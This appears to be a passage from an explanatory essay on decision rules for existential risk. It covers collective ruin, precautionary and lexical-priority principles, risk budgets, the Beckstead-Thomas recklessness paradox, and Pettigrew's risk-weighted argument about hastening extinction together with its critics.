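Each tribe does better by building the weapon, whatever the others do. But when all of them build it, each has a 78% chance of survival instead of 85%, and the chance of extinction rises from almost nothing to about 18%.

Decision-makers may each accept a small risk of existential catastrophe because the action looks worthwhile to them, but any one of these risks can end the future for all of them. Rozendal (2020), in *The problem of collective ruin*, compares such situations to the prisoner's dilemma and the tragedy of the commons, in which people who each pursue their own interest leave everyone worse off.

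The actors don't have to be enemies. A country with 1% of the world's population might consider a research project that would bring it one year's worth of its own welfare, at a 1 in 100,000 risk of human extinction. If everyone's future is worth 10,000 years of welfare, the country's expected loss is a tenth of a year, so the project looks very worthwhile to it. For humanity, the benefit is a hundredth of a year and the expected loss is a tenth. A thousand such projects would bring humanity ten years' worth of welfare and an expected loss of about 100 years, even though most people wouldn't notice the risk from any one of them.

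Rozendal advises against any action that could increase the risk of existential catastrophe unless it has obvious wider benefits that outweigh the risk. This allows a dangerous project that would make humanity safer overall. But the people who decide whether the benefits are obvious are often the ones who want to go ahead, and if a thousand groups each make that judgment, some will be too optimistic. Giving every group a veto would instead let the most pessimistic group stop a project that would have protected everyone.

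All 20 tribes would gain from an agreement not to build the weapon, but each would have a reason to break it secretly, because doing so would raise its own chance of survival from 85% to 94%. To trust one another, the tribes would need a way to detect the weapon early and a penalty large enough to outweigh that gain.

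## Rules that put avoiding ruin before everything else

The 20 tribes might agree more easily on a rule that left less to estimate. The break-even rule requires a figure for the stake, V, which every tribe could adjust in its own favor. Several writers have proposed rules that put avoiding ruin ahead of all other gains, whatever the size of V. Maxipok sounds similar, but Bostrom offers it as a rule of thumb and bases it on the enormous value of the future.

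### Infinite cost

Taleb and colleagues treat ruin as infinitely bad because they add up harm for as long as the destruction lasts, and ruin lasts forever. Multiplying an infinite harm by any probability above zero gives an infinite expected loss, which gains can't offset because they assume gains are always finite. This applies even to someone who thinks the risk is probably zero but isn't sure.

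If a loss is infinite because it lasts forever, then losses much smaller than ruin are infinite too. A nation that loses a cathedral in a fire loses it forever, and a small loss every year without end adds up to infinity. A permanent gain, such as the eradication of a disease, would also be infinite. Taleb and colleagues could reply that the gain will end when humanity dies out, but then the loss from ruin is finite too, because it consists only of the years that humanity would otherwise have had.

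Broome (2013), in *A small chance of disaster*, shows that a disaster can justify caution even if it is only finitely bad. Under ordinary expected utility, a small chance of disaster can be the most important consideration if the disaster is bad enough. How bad it would be is a moral question, but Broome thinks the badness must be finite, since humans are a finite species on a finite planet.

Like logarithmic utility, infinite cost can't rank options that all carry some chance of ruin, so it can't even recommend a free safeguard.

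Taleb and colleagues reply that their principle applies only to systemic ruin. They would use it to severely restrict genetically modified crops, which they think could cause harm worldwide, but not to rule out nuclear energy, whose harm they consider more limited and better understood. People can often tell from how a system is connected whether harm could spread, without calculating probabilities.

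This restriction keeps the principle from forbidding everyday risks, but it doesn't help with the remaining cases. Restricting modified crops might make a famine slightly more likely, and a famine might lead to a war that ends in ruin. If ruin is infinitely bad, a defender can't dismiss this possibility as too remote unless its probability is exactly zero. The principle's advice therefore depends on a judgment about which risks are real, and treating ruin as infinitely bad doesn't help make that judgment.

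### Strict priority

A group can avoid infinities by minimizing the chance of ruin first and considering other gains only to break ties. Let R(A) be the chance of ruin if the group chooses option A, and let E(A) be the expected value of A's other costs and benefits. The group should choose B over A if

R(B) < R(A), or R(B) = R(A) and E(B) > E(A).

Philosophers call this a lexical rule because it works like alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* (Stefánsson, 2024) examines a version defended by Bartha, DesRoches and Steel. This version satisfies every standard axiom of expected utility theory except continuity. Continuity implies that a good enough chance of a better outcome can justify some risk of any outcome, however terrible.

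Strict priority correctly ranks a 1% risk of ruin as better than a 99% risk, and it supports the safeguard that requires no sacrifice. But it demands too much when a safeguard does require one. If V is 10,000 years, the break-even rule would have the group give up about a third of a second's worth of welfare to lower the chance of ruin by one in a trillion. For the same reduction, strict priority would have the group give up every comfort it has, for as long as it lasts, provided the sacrifice didn't itself make ruin more likely.

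Ties are also very rare, because almost any large decision changes the chance of ruin slightly, if only by affecting who becomes a scientist or a head of state. Welfare would therefore hardly ever influence a choice. Huemer (2010) warns in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that theories with this structure may become irrelevant to decisions, absurdly demanding or paradoxical once probabilities are involved.

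Stefánsson's example is the Large Hadron Collider, which the physics laboratory CERN switched on in 2008. A few critics, including the biochemist Otto Rössler, had feared that it might create a black hole and destroy humanity. CERN's safety review found no danger, because nature had already produced such collisions many times. Stefánsson agrees that the experiment was justified, but doubts that anyone could have been 100% certain the critics were wrong. If canceling carried no risk of destroying humanity, strict priority would have required CERN to cancel, however small the chance of disaster and however valuable the science.

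Canceling might also have carried risks, since a better understanding of physics could one day help people survive some other danger. Strict priority would then require CERN to compare two tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate, and to decide solely on the result.

Strict priority also requires a sharp line between ruin and setbacks. Extinction may provide one, but many other disasters are a matter of degree. Stefánsson imagines a government that treats a certain number of patients in intensive care as catastrophic. It would let the number rise to one below that threshold for a large enough economic gain, but no gain could justify any risk of reaching the threshold. A similar problem arises for existential catastrophe if, as Greaves suggests, it means losing a large fraction of the future's expected value. With a cutoff of 50%, a group would weigh a risk of losing 49% of that value against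 ordinary benefits, but no such benefit could justify any risk of losing 50%.

The rule's defenders argue that when a catastrophe is possible and nobody knows the probabilities, simply giving priority to avoiding it may lead to better decisions in practice than calculating with invented numbers. Stefánsson accepts that this may be true even for some extremely important decisions. This argument is a good reason to use the rule as an approximation, but not to follow it when the benefit is obviously enormous and the added risk is obviously tiny.

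Strict priority is most reasonable when a group has already decided how much to spend on safety and only has to divide the money to maximize its chance of surviving every danger. Elga and colleagues (2025) studied how people divide such budgets. Suppose spending the whole budget on one disaster would cut its probability from 40% to 35%, while spending it all on another would cut its probability from 10% to 1%. If the two are independent, the chance of surviving both is 58.5% with the first option and 59.4% with the second. The less likely disaster should get the money because money does more to prevent it.

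### Gardiner's and Kavka's principles

Some philosophers would give priority to avoiding disaster only under certain conditions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes the core precautionary principle that Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006. The principle relies on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is best. To use maximin, a group has to rank the outcomes but doesn't need their probabilities.

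Maximin is too cautious as a general rule. If one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5, it selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore adopts four conditions based on the work of the philosopher John Rawls:

1. The probabilities are unknown, or any estimates are extremely unreliable.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
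3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes considered are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance, and he thinks the principle also fits the case for precautions against climate change. The conditions remove most of the absurd results, and much of this is due to the second condition. But people who care little about gains above a certain level have a utility function that is nearly flat beyond it, so maximizing expected utility would often lead them to be cautious too. The economist Jonathan Aldred takes the condition to mean, more strongly, that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. This brings back the main difficulty with strict priority, although the fourth condition excludes far-fetched threats.

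*There is no core to precaution* (2009) challenges Gardiner's claim that his principle matches our intuitions about central cases. It argues that various precautionary practices in navigation fit those intuitions better, and that these practices can't be ranked by strength. A navigator may be cautious in several ways without comparing worst cases.

Comparing worst cases can even make ruin more likely. In an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a lake seems to be dying, and people can treat it with iron acetate. Scientists disagree about whether the lake will survive only if treated, recover anyway, or die regardless. The treatment would also harm animals that drink from the lake. The worst case with treatment is a dead lake and sick animals, and the worst case without it is only a dead lake, so maximin rejects the treatment. Strict priority would recommend it, because it might save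 the lake. Gardiner could reply that his conditions aren't met, because neither option guarantees an acceptable minimum. But then a group that faces a serious risk of ruin whatever it does can't use his principle to decide.

Gregory Kavka designed his disaster avoidance principle for a choice in which every option risks disaster. In 1980, he considered a superpower that can either keep its nuclear weapons and run a smaller risk of nuclear war, or give them up and run a greater risk of domination by its rival. He thought neither expected utility nor maximin could plausibly settle this choice when the probabilities were so uncertain. His principle recommends the option with the lower chance of disaster, even if that disaster would be worse. He concluded that a utilitarian could permit nuclear deterrence.

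Suppose keeping the weapons carries a 5% chance of a war that ends in extinction, while disarming carries a 40% chance of domination and no chance of war. Kavka's principle favors keeping the weapons, whereas a rule that gives strict priority to preventing extinction favors disarming. The expected losses depend on how long domination would last. If V is 10,000 years and temporary domination would destroy 50 years of welfare, disarming loses 20 years in expectation and keeping the weapons loses 500. If domination would be permanent and destroy 90% of V, disarming loses 3,600 years.

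Kavka's principle is therefore reasonable only if the disasters are about equally bad. We often know that one disaster would be far worse than another, even though nobody knows exactly how bad each would be. A rule that ignores this difference could recommend accepting a 5% chance of extinction to avoid a 40% chance of a harsh but temporary occupation.

Some defenders of precaution think that criticisms based on probabilities don't apply to their rules, which are meant for cases where no probabilities are available. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* argues that proofs that precautionary rules conflict with other plausible principles of choice can be extended to those cases.

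### A limit on the chance of ruin

A group could instead accept a chance of ruin up to some limit, such as one in a million, and choose the option with the highest expected value within that limit. This rule is related to the "safety first" rule for investors that the economist A. D. Roy published in 1952. Roy's rule minimizes the chance of falling below a disastrous level of wealth, so it is closer to strict priority. Later economists set a limit on that chance and maximized the expected return within it.

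A limit allows the group to continue ordinary life, and it doesn't require an infinite sacrifice for a one in a trillion reduction in risk. But if the group applies the limit to each project separately, it can approve a thousand independent projects that each carry a one in a million risk. Their combined risk is about one in a thousand, far above what the group would accept from a single project. Stefánsson describes the same problem for regulators, who might allow each of many chemicals but forbid all of them together, even if they don't interact.

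The natural reply is to set one risk budget for the whole group. For example, humanity might allow itself a total added risk of one in a thousand per century. Each project that adds risk would use up part of the budget, and any project that makes humanity safer would add to it. Counting only added risk also avoids the problem that background risk might put every option over the limit.

To get the most from a shared risk budget, humanity should approve the projects with the greatest benefit per unit of risk until the budget is used up. If the last project approved brings everyone two days' worth of welfare at a one in a million risk, humanity is acting as if V were two million days, or about 5,500 years. If V is actually 10,000 years, that project's expected loss of 3.7 days exceeds its benefit, so the budget is too generous. If V is less than 5,500 years, the budget may be too strict.

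A risk budget is a way of applying the break-even rule without assigning a value to V. It may still be useful, because governments might agree more easily on a number for acceptable risk than on the value of the distant future. But someone would have to track every project in the world. Stefánsson notes that a regulator can safely apply such rules only by remembering all past decisions and foreseeing all future ones. A budget that humanity renews every century would also let the risks build up again.

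Some versions go further and ignore any risk below the limit. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that this makes people indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one of the same probability. Their choices also depend on how they describe the possibilities. For example, a three-in-a-million risk from a new virus is above a limit of one in a million, but if people list four equally likely strains separately, each falls below the limit and is ignored. A rule that limits the risk of ruin but still subtracts the expected loss from it avoids these problems.

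No version avoids the problem of a sharp limit. Suppose CERN ignores risks below some limit, and its estimate after Rössler's warning is just under that limit. If a second professor's agreement raises the estimate slightly above the limit, CERN must give up the experiment, whatever its benefits. A vague limit seems more sensible because no single professor would decide the outcome, although enough of them together would. But Stefánsson argues that a vague limit can lead a group to prefer each of a series of slightly riskier options to the one before, yet prefer the first to the last. If the group avoids this cycle, it may find that neither of two neighboring options is permissible.

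### Recklessness, timidity and non-transitivity

*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) shows that such difficulties aren't limited to rules about ruin. In its main example, a person on their deathbed holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9% and otherwise nothing. If the person accepts, he offers further trades, each of which multiplies the prize by ten and the chance of winning by 0.999.

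| Trades accepted | Years of happy life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 36.8% |
| 5,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ | 0.7% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks like a bargain, yet someone who accepts all of them will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must have at least one of three unattractive features:

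- **Recklessness.** For any finite prize, however good, and any chance above zero, however small, there is some finite prize so large that this chance of winning it is better than getting the first prize for certain.
- **Timidity.** For any percentage, however small, there is some chance of some finite prize that is at least as good as a chance lower by that percentage of any other finite prize, however large.
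- **Non-transitivity.** Some prospect A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

Refusing one of the devil's trades isn't necessarily timid in this sense. A person might refuse a trade for ten times as many years but accept one for a thousand times as many. But if some prize is always large enough to make up for a 0.1% lower chance, the devil can build a new chain of trades from those prizes and lead the person to the same end. To stop for good, the person must reach a point where no finite prize would make up for the lower chance.

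The rules about ruin all forbid further trades at some point. If losing means immediate death, rules that treat ruin as infinitely bad or give avoiding it strict priority forbid the first trade, whatever the prize. A rule that limits total risk to 5% allows 51 trades, which bring the risk to just under 5%, but forbids the 52nd even if the prize is a trillion times larger than the devil's usual offer.

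A limit on how good outcomes can be also stops the chain, but less abruptly. Suppose x years of happy life have a value of x/(x + 1,000), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. The person should then accept six trades, for a 99.4% chance of a million years. A million years has a value of about 0.999, so no finite number of extra years can make up for a further 0.1% cut in the chance of getting them. This person is willing to take risks when they have little to lose, but becomes very cautious once their prospects are good.

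Beckstead and Thomas argue that timidity has serious drawbacks. They imagine a rescue with a 10% chance of success that would save 1,000 lives. They then change it so that, if it succeeds, it has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 lives and otherwise saves 999. This seems much better. The next change raises the larger number to 100,000 and lowers the smaller one to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the rescue has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. If a theory implies that this is no better than the original rescue, it also implies that at least one of the changes was not an improvement, although each risks only one more life for a very likely tenfold gain.

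When timidity comes from a limit on total value, remote events can also affect what people ought to do. If enough good things had happened in other galaxies, total value might already be so close to its limit that lifting a billion people out of extreme poverty would add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas find this deeply implausible, since those events have nothing to do with the people who need help. The argument has less force against a limit on the value of one person's life, because someone's past years seem relevant to how much they would gain from living longer.

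A limit can also lead to strange rankings of ordinary gambles. Suppose 10¹⁰ happy years are already very close to the limit. A coin flip between 10¹⁰ happy years and one hour of misery could then rank above a flip between 10⁸⁰ happy years and two hours of misery. The extra hour of misery outweighs the extra happy years because those years add almost no value so close to the limit.

Someone who finds these results unacceptable can maximize expected value with no limit on value, but that is reckless. Each of the devil's trades multiplies the expected number of happy years by 10 × 0.999, or 9.99, so there is never a reason to stop. In general, a chance p of winning y is better than getting x for certain whenever y is greater than x/p. A one-in-a-trillion chance of slightly more than 100 trillion happy years is therefore better than 100 happy years for certain. Giving extra weight to bad outcomes,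 as Buchak's rule does, makes the required prize larger but doesn't prevent recklessness unless utility has a limit.

A reckless total utilitarian can justify enormous sacrifices to prevent extinction, but by the same reasoning should accept almost certain extinction in exchange for a small chance of a sufficiently larger future. This may surprise people who are drawn to total utilitarianism because of the weight it gives to preventing extinction. A rule that gives strict priority to avoiding extinction never recommends this trade.

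The remaining option is to accept every trade but still consider the first ticket better than the last. Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave it to other philosophers. Its practical drawback is that the person might pay a fee to exchange the last ticket for the first, then accept the whole series again, ending up with the last ticket and less money.

Recklessness is even harder to accept when payoffs can be infinite. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless theory ranks any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, above any certain finite payoff. This mirrors treating ruin as infinitely bad. Someone who believes in both infinite losses and infinite gains has no obvious way to compare an action that might cause ruin with one that might prevent an endless paradise.

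Doubting that recklessness is correct may not be enough to avoid it. People who are unsure which moral theory is true are commonly advised to weight each theory's verdict by its probability and maximize the expected result. Beckstead and Thomas argue that anyone who does this and gives a reckless theory any credence at all must be reckless too. A person who is 99% confident that value has a limit would demand larger prizes, but for every trade the devil could still offer a prize large enough that they would accept.

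## Why aversion to risk is not always aversion to extinction

The rules in the previous section treat ruin as the worst possible outcome. But humanity might survive for a very long time in such misery that extinction would have been better. A risk-averse person gives extra weight to the worst outcome, so if that outcome is prolonged misery, risk aversion may count in favor of extinction.

### Building up from the worst outcome

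Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, described earlier for options with two outcomes, works for any number of them. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, sets out the calculation as a series of steps. Start with the utility of the worst outcome, since the group is certain to do at least that well. Then add the improvement from the worst outcome to the next worst, multiplied by a function r of the chance of doing at least that well, and continue up to the best outcome:

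u₁ + r(p₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

Here u₁ is the utility of the worst outcome, u₂ is the utility of the next worst, and p₂ is the chance of getting u₂ or better. The function r rises from 0 when an improvement is impossible to 1 when it is certain. As before, setting r(p) = p gives ordinary expected utility.

When ruin is the worst outcome, this rule produces ruin aversion. In the earlier example with r(p) = p², someone would pay up to 1.99 to remove a 1% risk of losing 100, although the expected loss is only 1.

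According to Mogensen, Buchak thinks a reasonable person could care about the worse half of outcomes five times as much as the better half, but not much more. For a coin flip, p² gives the worse result three times the weight of the better one, and p³ gives it seven times the weight. Buchak's suggested limit corresponds to an exponent of about 2.6.

### An outcome worse than extinction

Now suppose the future has three possible outcomes. Lasting misery is worth −100 and has a 10% chance, extinction is worth 0 and has a 40% chance, and lasting happiness is worth 100 and has a 50% chance. The expected value is 40. With r(p) = p², the score is

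−100 + 0.9² × 100 + 0.5² × 100 = 6.

With p³, it falls to −14.6. The table shows how much weight each outcome receives.

| Outcome | Value | Probability | Weight with p² | Weight with p³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misery | −100 | 10% | 19% | 27.1% |
| Extinction | 0 | 40% | 56% | 60.4% |
| Happiness | 100 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Score of the whole prospect | | 40 | 6 | −14.6 |

Certain extinction scores 0 under all three rules, so someone who uses p³ prefers it to this future, while someone who uses p² doesn't. The preference changes at an exponent of about 2.25, which is within Buchak's limit.

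Someone who prefers certain extinction to a gamble can still want extinction to be less likely. Suppose happiness remains five times as likely as misery. Raising the chance of extinction from 40% to 50% lowers the p³ score from −14.6 to −15.7, while cutting it to 30% raises the score to −11.2. If extinction were impossible, the score would be 15.7, the best result for this chooser. A mixture of survival and extinction can score worse than certain survival or certain extinction because the rule breaks the axiom of independence. Whether a cautious person should work against extinction therefore depends on the odds of each kind of future.

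### Pettigrew's argument

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, supplies some odds and uses them to challenge longtermism, the view that the most urgent priority is to secure a long and good future. *The Monist* published the final version (2024). Pettigrew isn't advocating extinction. He hopes that the paper won't change where anyone donates, and he says he doesn't know what overall conclusion to draw. The argument has four main premises:

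1. The value of a future is the total happiness of everyone who lives in it, minus their total suffering.
2. Making extinction less likely makes long futures of every kind more likely, including miserable ones.
3. The right way to pursue this value under uncertainty is to maximize its risk-weighted expectation.
4. The choice should be risk-averse, either because the person choosing is or because the people affected are.

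The first premise is the total view, which many longtermists accept. For the sake of argument, Pettigrew adopts it and also assumes that the worst pain is as bad as the greatest pleasure is good.

Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* (2021), an earlier statement of the argument, supports the next premise with the example of virologists who create dangerous viruses to prepare for them. A virus might escape, or someone might use it to hold whole societies to ransom. Even if neither happens, preventing extinction leaves both good and bad futures possible. Longtermists usually expect the good ones to be much more likely, because human welfare has risen so much, and Pettigrew grants this.

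His model has four possible futures. In the two extreme ones, ten billion people are alive at any time for a billion years, which makes 10¹⁹ years of life in all. The unit of value is one year of extraordinarily happy life.

| Future | Value | Chance if the donor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% |
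| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can give to one of two imaginary charities or to neither. The Happy Future Fund lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation, which works toward a painless end to humanity, raises it by the same amount. The chances of the other futures rise or fall in proportion.

Someone who maximizes expected value should give to the Happy Future Fund, because this adds about a billion happy years in expectation, while saving 100 young children from a fatal illness would add only about 7,000 years of life.

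The ranking reverses if r(p) is p raised to the power 1.5. Pettigrew calls this moderate risk aversion, since it makes a 50% chance of 100 worth about 35 and an 80% chance worth about 72. The 1 in 10 million chance of misery gets a weight of about 1.5 in 10 million, and the 1 in 100,000 chance of happiness about 0.3 in 10 million. Misery therefore counts nearly five times as much as happiness, although it is a hundred times less likely. The Quiet End Foundation scores best, then doing nothing, then the Happy Future Fund. Pettigrew reports this result for exponents above 1.5, and by his formula the ranking changes at about 1.41.

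### Why risk aversion might be required

Pettigrew argues that the total view ranks outcomes but does not settle how to pursue the best ones under uncertainty. Doing so requires a theory of rational choice, and he thinks a good theory must allow for caution. His example is a birdwatcher who enjoys each new species equally. She can visit a reserve where she will certainly see 49 new species, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Choosing the first reserve seems rational, although the expected number at the second is 50.

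If each person should use their own attitude to risk, the argument applies only to donors who are cautious enough. Pettigrew also gives a version that applies to everyone. Eight hikers are roped together, and their leader has to decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch below the summit. If she falls, they all fall. All eight value the summit and their safety equally, but three are cautious enough to want to turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should lead them down, even though the other five would go on.

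Pettigrew infers that people who make choices that could harm others should combine the attitudes of everyone affected and give extra weight to the more cautious. This is milder than Buchak's principle, which tells people to assume the most cautious reasonable attitude unless they know that the person affected has a different one. Pettigrew considers that too strict because a government, for example, may build nuclear power stations even if some citizens reasonably think the danger outweighs the benefit. But most people are averse to risk, and he expects future people to be too, so even a donor who is neutral about risk may have to choose the Quiet End Foundation.

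### How fragile the numbers are

Pettigrew shows that his result holds whatever the initial chance of extinction, and it also holds under large changes in how much the charities can achieve. But it is much more sensitive to the chance of a long miserable future, for which there is hardly any evidence. With an exponent of 1.5, the Happy Future Fund wins if that chance is below about 1 in 24 million, instead of 1 in 10 million. With an exponent of 2, it wins below about 1 in 100 million.

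The result also depends on how bad the miserable future is. With an exponent of 1.5, the Happy Future Fund wins if that future is less than about 41% as bad as the happy one is good. With an exponent of 2, the threshold is about 10%. Pettigrew considers several reasons for thinking that the best futures matter more than the worst. For example, a flourishing civilization might produce art and science that are valuable in themselves, while a miserable one would lack them. He accepts that enough value of this kind would change the result. The happy future would have to be about three times as valuable with an exponent of 1.5, by his formula, and nine times as valuable with 1.6.

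He is less persuaded that the existence of intelligent beings is good no matter how they live. He thinks they matter because of what they can do, such as create and love, and in the miserable future they never do these things. He has a similar doubt about appealing to people's wish for humanity to survive, since most of them want it to survive in a good state.

Counting animals or artificial minds may even strengthen his argument. It adds possible suffering as well as possible happiness, and human progress can make life worse for other species, as farming has. Some people also think the worst suffering is far worse than the greatest happiness is good. If it were more than about 100 times as bad, maximizing expected value would favor the Quiet End Foundation in this model without any aversion to risk. A concave utility function for total welfare could have the same effect, by making further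 misery count for more than further happiness.

A deeper problem is that an attitude to risk that looks moderate for a coin flip can be extreme for a very small chance. If a chance p is given weight p^1.5, saving one person for certain is better than a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving 30 million, although the gamble would save 300 in expectation. All the functions Pettigrew tests are powers of p, and they treat small chances of great benefits similarly.

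Other functions are just as cautious at ordinary odds but give small chances much more weight. Under r(p) = 0.4p + 0.6p², for example, a 50% chance of 100 is worth 35 and an 80% chance is worth about 70. A 1 in 100,000 chance of happiness gets 40% of its usual weight, compared with only 0.3% under the exponent of 1.5, and the Happy Future Fund comes out ahead by a wide margin. People's choices between nature reserves can't show which function better describes their attitude to odds of 1 in 100,000, so "moderate" risk aversion doesn't establish Pettigrew's conclusion.

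This matters even more for the version that combines many people's attitudes. Pettigrew suggests a weighted average of their risk functions as one way to combine them. Suppose 98% of the weight goes to people who use p² and 2% to people who are neutral about risk. The neutral group then provides nearly all the weight on the happy future, so the average favors the Happy Future Fund even though a large majority of people are cautious.

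### Whether other people's attitudes to risk should count

In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, a companion paper in *The Monist*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) doubt that a donor should adopt other people's attitudes to risk at all. Buchak takes such an attitude to be a person's own judgment about how to pursue their goals. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh see little reason for anyone else to follow that judgment, except perhaps the person's legal proxy or elected representative.

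Attitudes to risk may matter because they reflect what is best for each person. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show the difficulty with this view by describing two policies that affect only Ann and Bob. The columns show the chance of each result.

| | 1% | 1% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy: Ann gets | Small benefit | Small benefit | Small benefit |
| First policy: Bob gets | Large benefit | Nothing | Nothing |
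| Second policy: Ann gets | Large benefit | Nothing | Small benefit |
| Second policy: Bob gets | Small benefit | Small benefit | Nothing |

As in Allais's choices, a risk-weighted rule allows both of them to prefer the first policy. Ann prefers a certain small benefit, and Bob, who will probably get nothing either way, prefers a chance of the large one. Yet in every column both policies provide the same two benefits and differ at most in who gets which, so an impartial planner should presumably find them equally good. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh conclude that preferences about risk probably don't reflect people's best interests, at least if the risk-weighted rule correctly describes rational preferences.

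Pettigrew accepts that his approach can override what everyone affected wants, but he thinks any plausible rule based on total welfare can do the same. In his example, one person is neutral about risk and the other is slightly averse to it. In the first arrangement, the neutral person takes a coin flip between gaining 12 units of welfare and losing 8, and the cautious person gets nothing. In the second, the cautious person takes the flip and the neutral person gets 1 unit. Both people prefer the first arrangement, but the second yields one more unit of total welfare however the coin lands.

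Mogensen thinks this reply misses the reason for considering other people's attitudes to risk. If we consider them out of respect, it would be odd to ignore what everyone prefers. Respect seems to require evaluating each person's prospects by that person's own attitude and then combining the results. Pettigrew instead adds up everyone's welfare in each outcome and applies one combined attitude to the totals. That suits a total utilitarian, but it gives Ann and Bob's two policies the same value.

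According to Mogensen, Pettigrew answered in 2023 that only the choice of risk function has to be justifiable to the people affected, since morality already settles how to value the outcomes. Mogensen replies that a duty to justify that choice to them must rest on something other than producing good outcomes, so a strict total utilitarian could reject the duty and stay neutral about risk. This is a good objection to the version of the argument meant for everyone, but it doesn't affect a total utilitarian who is already averse to risk.

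The intuition about the hikers may also have a simpler explanation. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest that the leader should turn back because she shouldn't expose others to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This explains why a doctor may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing the patient's general attitude to risk. But a consent requirement is hard to apply to Pettigrew's choice, because future people can't consent to either charity's plans.

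### People who may never exist

Future people create a further problem, because today's decisions affect who they will be and how cautious they are. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone deciding when to have a child. A child born in the parent's turbulent twenties would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up averse to risk. A different child, born in the parent's stable thirties, would certainly have a satisfactory life but would grow up to love risk. Either choice turns out to be wrong by the resulting child's attitude to risk, since the cautious child's attitude favors having waited and the other child's favors having taken the chance.

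One solution is to judge each option by the attitudes to risk that people would have if someone chose it, but this can require choosing an option that is worse whatever happens. Suppose a couple can live in a quiet suburb, where their child would grow up cautious, or in a city, where the child would grow up to love risk. The child has the same even chance of a happy or unhappy life in both places, but either life would be slightly better in the suburb. The city gamble may still score higher by a risk-lover's attitude than the suburban one does by a cautious person's, in which case the couple would have to choose the city.

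Pettigrew recognizes part of this difficulty and claims only that a donor should reject a risky option if the attitudes of every population that might exist would count against it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that this condition will often hold.

Mogensen's method is also hard to apply to future people. A person who might never exist has no level of welfare in the outcomes where they don't exist, so we can't say how good the whole gamble is for them. Some philosophers would give nonexistence a welfare of zero, but Mogensen finds this incredible. Counting only people who are certain to exist would avoid the problem but leave out nearly everyone in the distant future.

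He also considers working out each person's prospects assuming a particular population exists, and then applying the risk-weighted rule to the possible populations. In his example, a gamble with three equally likely outcomes scores 6.67. Adding one person with a life worth living to one outcome lowers the score to 4.56, although nobody else is worse off. The score falls because two outcomes now contain the same people, so the method evaluates them together, and risk-weighted scores depend on how the outcomes are grouped.

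### Whether hastening extinction would reduce the risk of misery

Even someone who should be very averse to risk has better ways to avoid a miserable future than causing extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest working directly against the likely causes of misery, such as permanent totalitarianism, war and factory farming. Whatever one's attitude to risk, a given reduction in the chance of misery is better if it makes a good or middling future more likely than if it makes extinction more likely.

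Pettigrew's own figures make this objection especially strong. The Quiet End Foundation raises the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 but lowers the chance of misery by only about one in a trillion, or about 0.001% of the original risk. A charity that achieved the same small cut by making tyranny less likely would score better, without changing the chance of extinction.

Pettigrew considers donations that also improve the odds among the surviving futures, and assumes that both charities could do this equally well. With an exponent of 1.5, the Happy Future Fund soon becomes the better choice. With 1.7, it becomes better only once happiness is nearly ten times more likely relative to misery than before. But both charities change the risk of extinction, whereas Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's alternative is to spend all the money on preventing misery.

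Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that realistic attempts at extinction could make misery more likely. This is their answer to a defender who might reply that tyranny could always return unless humanity goes extinct. Voluntary extinction is very improbable because so many people want children, and even the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement expects to fail. The remaining methods include war, deliberate climate change and the reckless development of artificial intelligence, and any of them might leave survivors in a much worse world. In Pettigrew's model, raising the chance of misery by one in a trillion would cancel the benefit of the attempt.

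This seems the most convincing reply to the practical conclusion, because it works even if all four premises are true. It leaves open whether someone who could choose a painless extinction with no side effects should prefer it to a risky future.

### Whether to weight risks at all

Someone who finds that preference absurd can reject the total view, the assumption about how bad misery is, or the risk-weighted rule. Critics of the rule usually object that it can lead people to abandon their plans and refuse information. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that it can discourage people from waiting to gain a useful ability.

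In one example, civilizations on two planets have a 30% chance of both becoming dystopias, worth −100 each, and a 70% chance of both becoming utopias, worth 100 each. With r(p) = p², the gamble on one planet scores −2, so an empty planet, worth 0, ranks higher. Humanity can go extinct now, which leaves the gamble on the other planet in place. Or it can wait for a technology that has a 50% chance of letting it prevent civilization there, and then go extinct whether or not it succeeds. Going extinct now scores −2, while waiting scores −15.5.

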